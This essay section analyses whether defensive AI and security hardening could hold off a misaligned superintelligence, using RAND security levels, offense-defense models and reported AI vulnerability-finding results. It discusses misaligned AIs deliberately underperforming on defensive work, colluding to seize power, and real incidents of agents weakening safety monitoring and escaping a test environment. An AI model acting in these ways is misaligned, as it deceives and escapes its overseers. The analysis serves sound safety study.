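Companies also have to decide how expensive an attack to prepare for. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
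| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

The budget rises a thousandfold between levels 3 and 5. If money were the only difference between these attackers, a criminal syndicate could match a top state operation after ten doublings, which would take five years at *D* = 6 and ten months at *D* = 1. But state agencies also have access and infrastructure that take decades to build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn the highest level into detailed requirements, says they also have expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. AI could probably give a syndicate that expertise sooner than the access.

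The *SL5 Standard* says only that a data center built to it "could plausibly thwart" such operations. It also tries to preserve researchers' productivity, which is reasonable because a company may not adopt security it finds too burdensome. Participants in one online discussion of the levels took level 5 to mean that a top-priority state effort would fail 80–90% of the time over two years. A data center with an 85% chance of holding out over each two-year period has about a 61% chance of holding out for six years, even if the attacker never improves.

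The scale ends at level 5, which represents the best human institutions. A superintelligence might exceed that level, and no one has defined a level 6. It might also start inside the company's systems, if the attacker is the model whose weights the company is protecting.

### When delay is worth having

Delay clearly helps when the attacker has to use that time to do something defenders can see. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a 10% chance each month of noticing an intruder who is actively probing their systems. If a hundredfold hardening forces the intruder to probe for 40 months (*D* = 6), the chance of detection is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%. The chance falls to about 50% if the same hardening forces only 6.6 months of probing (*D* = 1).

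Address randomization is more useful than its 216-second delay suggests. Each wrong guess crashes part of the server, so the attack causes about 33,000 crashes in under four minutes. A person might miss them, but a program that stops the server after ten crashes would cut the attacker's chance of success to about 1 in 6,500. The attacker could still use the crashes to force the server offline, but that is usually better than losing control of it. Bank cards also rely on a limit on guesses. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, but it works because the cash machine allows only three tries. Faster computers don't help the thief, since the bank controls the number of guesses. The delay formula applies only where attackers set their own pace.

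Attackers set their own pace when they can work on their own computers. Anyone can download a website's public key and try to factor it without contacting the website again, so the owner can't notice. Attackers can also collect encrypted messages now and wait until they can decrypt them. The NSA says that adversaries are already doing this (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Later security improvements won't protect those messages, because the attackers have copies under the old encryption.

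Critics of d/acc have good reason to think that a superintelligence would prepare in secret. A failed attempt would warn people, and a superintelligence would have the patience to wait until success was nearly certain. Humans have also kept cryptographic secrets for a long time, as IBM and the NSA did with differential cryptanalysis. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA also kept secret the weakness announced in December. This is speculation, but people outside the agency could not easily rule it out, which is a problem for anyone who treats a decade without known attacks as evidence of safety.

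They also object that nobody knows when defense would catch up, or whether it would. An attacker whose output per dollar doubles every *D* months improves by a factor of 2^(12/*D*) each year, which is fourfold at *D* = 6 and 4,096-fold at *D* = 1. Defenders who make attacks ten times more expensive every year would pull ahead of an attacker improving fourfold but fall further behind each year against one improving 4,096-fold. In the second case, more hardening would only delay the loss.

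The objection is right about hardening that defenders have to keep repeating, but it is weaker when the delay gives them time to finish a lasting fix. A few months can be enough to disconnect a water plant's controls from the internet, and they stay disconnected however fast the attacker improves. Delay might also put off an attack until the attacker's chances of success look worse, which is when deterrence by partial failure might work.

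### What defenders have to finish in the time

The replacement of today's encryption shows how to judge whether a delay is long enough. If information must stay secret for *x* years and replacing the encryption takes *y* years, the old encryption has to last *x* + *y* years, because information encrypted on the last day of the replacement must also stay secret for *x* years. Michele Mosca, who works on quantum computing, popularized this rule. Medical records that must stay private for 20 years, on a system that takes three years to replace, need encryption that will last 23 years. At *D* = 6, that requires a margin of 2⁴⁶, or about 70 trillion.

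Deadlines for replacing the old encryption range from 2027 to 2035. An American executive order from June 2026 gives government agencies until 2035, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, as Matishak and Martin report. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. By the end of June 2027, an attacker at *D* = 6 will have improved about twofold, and one at *D* = 1 about 128-fold. Eight years at *D* = 6 would bring a 65,000-fold improvement. A plan that ends in 2035 therefore makes sense only if attackers improve fairly slowly or the old encryption has a very large security margin. The December announcement gives reason to doubt that the margin is that large.

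Defenders can also use the time to make the next replacement faster. Replacing an algorithm takes years mainly because engineers have built it into so many products, some of which nobody can update. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to switch as the real measure of readiness, ahead of confidence in any particular algorithm. That seems right against a smarter opponent, since defenders cannot know which algorithm will fail next. An organization that could switch in a week would need its old encryption to survive only a week after someone announced an attack, although messages already collected would still be exposed.

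In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers that assesses claimed breaks, gives similar advice about the replacements themselves. It recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematical foundations, and asks standards bodies to approve more varied designs even if they are less efficient. An attacker then has to break both schemes in a combination and cannot simply choose the easier one. This helps only if the two schemes do not share a weakness, and a superintelligence would be better able than the designers to tell whether they do.

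## Whether an aligned defensive AI could hold off a misaligned superintelligence

The critics' objection is about defenses that people design and test. Supporters of d/acc can reply that an AI could do this work instead. For example, engineers who cannot tell whether two encryption schemes share a weakness could ask an AI that can. An aligned superintelligence, one that reliably pursued the goals its developers and users intended, could look for attacks that people would never imagine and respond as fast as the attacker could act.

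This is probably the best reply available, but it works only if the defensive AI meets four requirements:

1. It is close enough to the attacker in ability to find most of what the attacker would find.
2. It is trustworthy.
3. It has done its work, including getting fixes installed, before the attack comes.
4. It has enough computing power to search widely and enough access to change the systems it protects.

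The requirements conflict with one another. If a company spends months making its AI trustworthy, that AI may fall behind others in ability, and the more access people give a defender, the more harm it can do if they were wrong to trust it.

Computing power could favor either side. A misaligned AI that had escaped onto stolen machines would control a tiny part of the world's computing power, so defenders could search far more than it could. In *AI 2027*, though, the misaligned AIs run on the leading companies' own machines, so the defenders would have less computing power.

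### What happens as both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked whether attackers or defenders gain when both invest more. In their model of software, a program has *N* flaws. The attacker spends effort *A* on finding them and the defender spends *D*, in units that each find one flaw on average. The attacker gets a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. If the two search independently, then

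expected zero-days = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. For a program with ten flaws, the formula gives:

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days if the attacker makes the same effort | Zero-days if the attacker makes three times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
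| 2 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender each search only a little for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching by both helps the attacker. It starts to help the defender once the defender has found more than half the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a defender with enough troops can cover the whole border.

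In the last column, an attacker that makes three times the defender's effort has a large advantage in the middle of the table but none at the bottom. This is encouraging for people facing a stronger opponent, because a defender that can find every flaw does not have to match the attacker.

The defender also does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws. If both find the same five of the ten, the attacker gets no zero-days instead of 2.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might find the same flaws more often than human searchers do, which would help defenders even before they had found most of the flaws.

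### When the flaws do not run out

In the model, nobody adds new flaws during the contest. Suppose instead that developers add ten flaws a month and the defender's monthly search finds 90% of the flaws present (invented figures). The number left after each search settles at about 1.1 instead of falling to zero. If AI lets the developers write ten times as much code of the same quality, about 11 flaws remain. Searching each version before release, as Buterin expects developers to do, shortens the time that most flaws are exposed, but the missed 10% are still released.

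New classes of attack are a different problem because a defender that doesn't recognize them won't find them by searching again with the same tools. Suppose the program has ten flaws that both sides can recognize and two that only the attacker understands. The defender can find all ten and still miss the other two, without knowing that any remain. A gap in ability matters most here, because a more capable defender might recognize the remaining flaws.

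Some contests never come to favor the defender, however many weapons both sides add. Suppose an attacker fires ten missiles at a ship, and the ship fires two interceptors at each, with a 70% chance of a hit per interceptor. Each missile has a 0.3², or 9%, chance of getting past both, so an average of 0.9 missiles get through. If both sides fire ten times as many, an average of nine get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that a ship could ever launch enough interceptors to block every path, since the interceptors would get in one another's way.

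The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a possible reason. Even a very capable protein-predicting AI may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker AI designed, so a defensive AI could lose to a less capable attacker. Air filters avoid this problem because they work without a cure.

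*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organizations with outdated security, points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result also assumes companies will invest in defense. If the defender in the table still finds only one flaw while the attacker finds all ten, the attacker gets nine zero-days.

### What defensive AI had fixed by November 2026

In the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it, but in practice someone also has to fix it. The best controlled test of whether AI can do both is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports the final results. Seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of real software, without human help, for 63 flaws that the organizers had planted. They found 54 (86%) and repaired 43 (68%),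 taking 45 minutes per patch on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% and repaired 25%.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They wrote patches for 11 of these, all in Java programs. They patched none of the six in C programs, as CyberScoop reported. The results on the planted flaws are good evidence that the systems work quickly and at low cost, about $152 per task. But someone had to think of each flaw in order to plant it, so the 86% doesn't show how well the systems would find flaws of a kind nobody had thought of.

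Google already uses AI agents to find and repair software flaws. In July 2025 it said that Big Sleep, an agent that had found a flaw in SQLite the year before, had found another that attackers knew about and were preparing to use. Google's threat analysts had supplied clues, and SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before the attackers used it. That October Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender, an agent that writes repairs. It had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, with a human researcher checking each one. CodeMender also added automatic bounds checks to parts of an image library called libwebp. DeepMind said these checks would have stopped attackers from exploiting a flaw they used against iPhones in 2023, along with most other buffer overflows in the same code. Against a superintelligence, such checks matter more than single fixes because they also protect against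 flaws nobody has found.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) reports that about 50 partner organizations found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software in roughly a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150. Companies using a related Anthropic product that runs on a weaker public model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, did not keep up. By May they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. On November 2, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or 12%. Developers may have fixed some of the rest without announcing it.

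Outside observers have been less impressed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), Schneier welcomed the discoveries but found the low number of patches strange, and objected that the company was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes between early September and early November. Curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of the 34 reports published about their program.

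The number of findings marked as duplicates also rose from 2 to 1,670 in those two months. Garrity blames the delay in fixing flaws, because the longer a flaw goes unfixed, the more likely someone else is to find and fix it first. The duplicates reflect badly on the project but may be good news for software users, because if independent searchers are increasingly finding the same flaws, defenders have the kind of overlap that helps them in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. The jump could also come from better record-keeping.

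In the model, the slow repairs help the attacker considerably. Suppose an attacker and a defender each find eight of a program's ten flaws. If the defender fixes all eight, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws. If the defender fixes only one of the eight, roughly the 12% rate, the attacker can expect 7.2. At that rate, a defensive AI that finds nearly every flaw would protect people little better than one that had barely searched. Mozilla's experience suggests that well-staffed organizations can avoid this when they control their own code.

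### How far behind a defender might be

One company's lead over the others may be short. In May Anthropic expected many other companies to develop models as capable as Mythos soon.

Such a lead helps defenders while it lasts if the company gives them access to its model first, as Project Glasswing did. But if the leading model were misaligned, the defenders would be behind. They might not know how far behind, because leading companies also have unreleased models, such as the ones that found the encryption weaknesses announced in December.

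A short lead in AI capability can make a large difference in finding software flaws. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos as it had found with an earlier Anthropic model in Firefox 148, which came out about two months before. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Even so, an attacker with Mythos could probably have found a couple of hundred flaws missed by defenders who had only the earlier model.

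Matching the attacker's general ability might not be enough, since a weak program beat the superhuman Go player KataGo by practicing against it. Defenders need AI systems that are good at attacking so they can find such weaknesses first. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues for building these systems, confining them to closely monitored test networks, and using what they learn to train agents that can only defend. The paper is about human criminals who want money. The proposal is riskier against a misaligned AI, because defenders would be training powerful attackers whose goals they might have misjudged.

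### Whether a six-month lead would decide the contest

In the July 2025 discussion of Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo feared that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose. The stronger AI might think of a strategy they had missed, or undermine their countermeasures. He would have been more optimistic about a gap of less than three months, but he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than that.

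Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, thought a six-month delay seemed fine, because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years. Let *L* be the attacker's lead, *T*(defense) the time the defender needs to put its protections in place, and *T*(attack) the time the attacker needs to prepare. The defender is ready first if

*L* + *T*(defense) < *T*(attack).

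Suppose an attacker needs 24 months to build a robot army and the defender starts six months later. Defenses that take 12 months to build will be ready six months before the army, but defenses that take 20 months will be two months late. The slowness of physical work therefore helps the defender only if its own physical work is fast enough to make up for the late start. Fitting air filters might be fast enough, but building a rival army probably wouldn't be.

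Hacking can take only hours, as it did at Hugging Face, so a six-month lead in hacking could be decisive unless defenders had already secured their systems. The size of the advantage also depends on how fast AI is improving. A six-month lead gives a twofold advantage if an AI's output per dollar doubles every six months, but a 64-fold advantage if it doubles every month. Davidson's argument therefore works best if AI improves gradually and the attacker needs factories.

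Davidson also concluded that if defenders can succeed while six months behind, the world is safer than it looks when one company solves alignment and its rivals don't. That is a reason not to merge all the leading projects into one, since the merged project might turn out to be misaligned and no other project would be close behind it.

### Defenses built by a misaligned AI

An AI that people wrongly trusted to defend them could deliberately do it badly. Demski and Kokotajlo expected misaligned AIs to withhold or weaken any defense that could stop them. Davidson doubted that AIs could do this undetected, and proposed a check. A company's staff could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for 50 of their own. If the experts came up with a great idea that the AI had left out, the staff would have some evidence that the AI was holding back,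 and could train it to stop.

Kokotajlo replied that people rarely agree on what such an omission means. He thinks OpenAI would be developing better ways to govern itself if its leaders really cared about preventing a concentration of power. But since experts disagree about what the company should do, it can do very little and still not look suspicious. A misaligned AI could likewise pursue many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that would work.

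Finnveden thought OpenAI would respond to pressure from the government and most of civil society, and that a company's staff have at least as much power over their own AI as those groups have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose whole staff distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining one whose leaders trusted it while a few junior employees worried.

Davidson's check would probably catch a careless AI. A more careful one could predict what the experts would say, include all of it, and withhold only the ideas that were beyond them, which are the ones people would want a superhuman defender for. Comparing lists also wouldn't reveal an AI that proposed the right project and then deliberately did it badly. Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect, as Taylor and colleagues' testers found. Davidson thought companies were unlikely to put in the effort and was unsure how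 much the check would help.

### Several misaligned AIs

If several companies build superintelligences, people might hope that the AIs will keep one another in check. Finnveden thought that if all of them were misaligned, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they would not make deals with people instead. A single AI that changed sides could expose all the others, and people could offer it a reward that courts would enforce. AIs planning to seize power by lying and breaking the law would have less reason to trust one another's promises.

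Thane Ruthenis, a commenter, considered any such deal worthless because people could neither enforce it nor check that the AI was keeping it. Ruthenis thought that if people asked the AI for tools to verify its promises, it would supply tools with hidden defects. Even mathematical proofs would be unsafe, in Ruthenis's view, because the AI could exploit bugs in the software that checks them or people's misunderstanding of what they prove. This is a reason to use a small proof checker that people wrote before the negotiations began, though people could still misunderstand the proofs.

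Whether an AI would accept a deal depends on how much it wants. Suppose it expects a joint takeover to succeed 80% of the time and to give it a third of the world's resources. People offer it 1% for informing on the others, and it is 95% sure they will pay. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should join the takeover, which is worth about 27 to it against less than 1 for informing. Now suppose that 1% of resources would satisfy 90% of its wants and a third would satisfy 98%. The takeover is then worth about 78 and informing about 86, so it should inform. (All these figures are invented, and they assume that an AI gets nothing if its plan fails.)

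Finnveden had specified AIs that are hungry for resources, and Davidson agreed that a large share would be much harder to offer credibly. Finnveden also doubted that people would act sensibly enough to make good offers, and he expected the AIs to ensure that each kept some power over the others after a takeover. He added that if the AIs were capable enough, people probably couldn't tell which of them were telling the truth about the rest.

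A larger conspiracy has more potential informers, but copies of the same model would probably make the same choice about whether to inform. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face joined in partly because they were inclined to help their peers. They were not plotting a takeover, but their behavior is some evidence that similar AIs can cooperate without anyone intending it.

### Trusting the defender

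The reply that AI can defend people against AI has a circularity problem. Buterin wanted defenses that would keep people safe without depending on good AIs being in charge. If the main defense is a superintelligence, people have to align it first, and the difficulty of doing that was a large part of the reason for wanting other defenses. Kokotajlo concluded that the best strategy is to ensure the most powerful AIs at any time are aligned, in which case some weaker misaligned ones might be tolerable.

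A defender's need for broad access makes the problem worse. An AI that can repair a power grid's software can also shut the grid down. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. A July notice on Anthropic's *Security* page describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. These incidents show that developers cannot yet rely on AI agents to stay within the limits set for them, which is a basic requirement for a defender. They don't show that the models were hostile, and none of the models were superintelligent.

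The problem is not completely circular, though, because defense could reduce the number of AIs that have to be aligned. Suppose five companies are close to the frontier and each independently has a 30% chance of aligning its AI (an invented figure). The chance that all five succeed is about 0.2%. If one aligned AI can protect the world from the other four, only one company has to succeed, and the chance that at least one does is about 83%.

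Demski argued that the companies' chances of success might not be independent, because even hundreds of companies would be training their AIs with similar methods on similar data. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds falls back to 30%. People would also have to know which AI was the aligned one. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought that learning to evaluate alignment by 2028 might matter more than building an aligned AI of human ability. An AI that was only somewhat superhuman might also have difficulty hiding a reliable test from people.

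The better people's ordinary defenses are, the surer they should be that a defensive AI is trustworthy before relying on it. Suppose people would survive an attack 20% of the time without a defensive AI, 80% of the time with a trustworthy one, and never with one that sided with the attacker. They should then rely on the AI only if they are more than 25% sure that it is trustworthy. If filters, proofs and disconnected systems raised their chance of surviving without the AI to 60%, they should need to be more than 75% sure. So even defenses too weak to stop a superintelligence reliably would let people be more careful about which AI they trusted.

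People can also reserve the most powerful AIs for work they can check, such as writing proofs or designing an air filter that engineers then test with harmless particles. Checking is much harder when an AI has to decide within seconds whether to disconnect a power station, and people most need an AI's help with such fast decisions.
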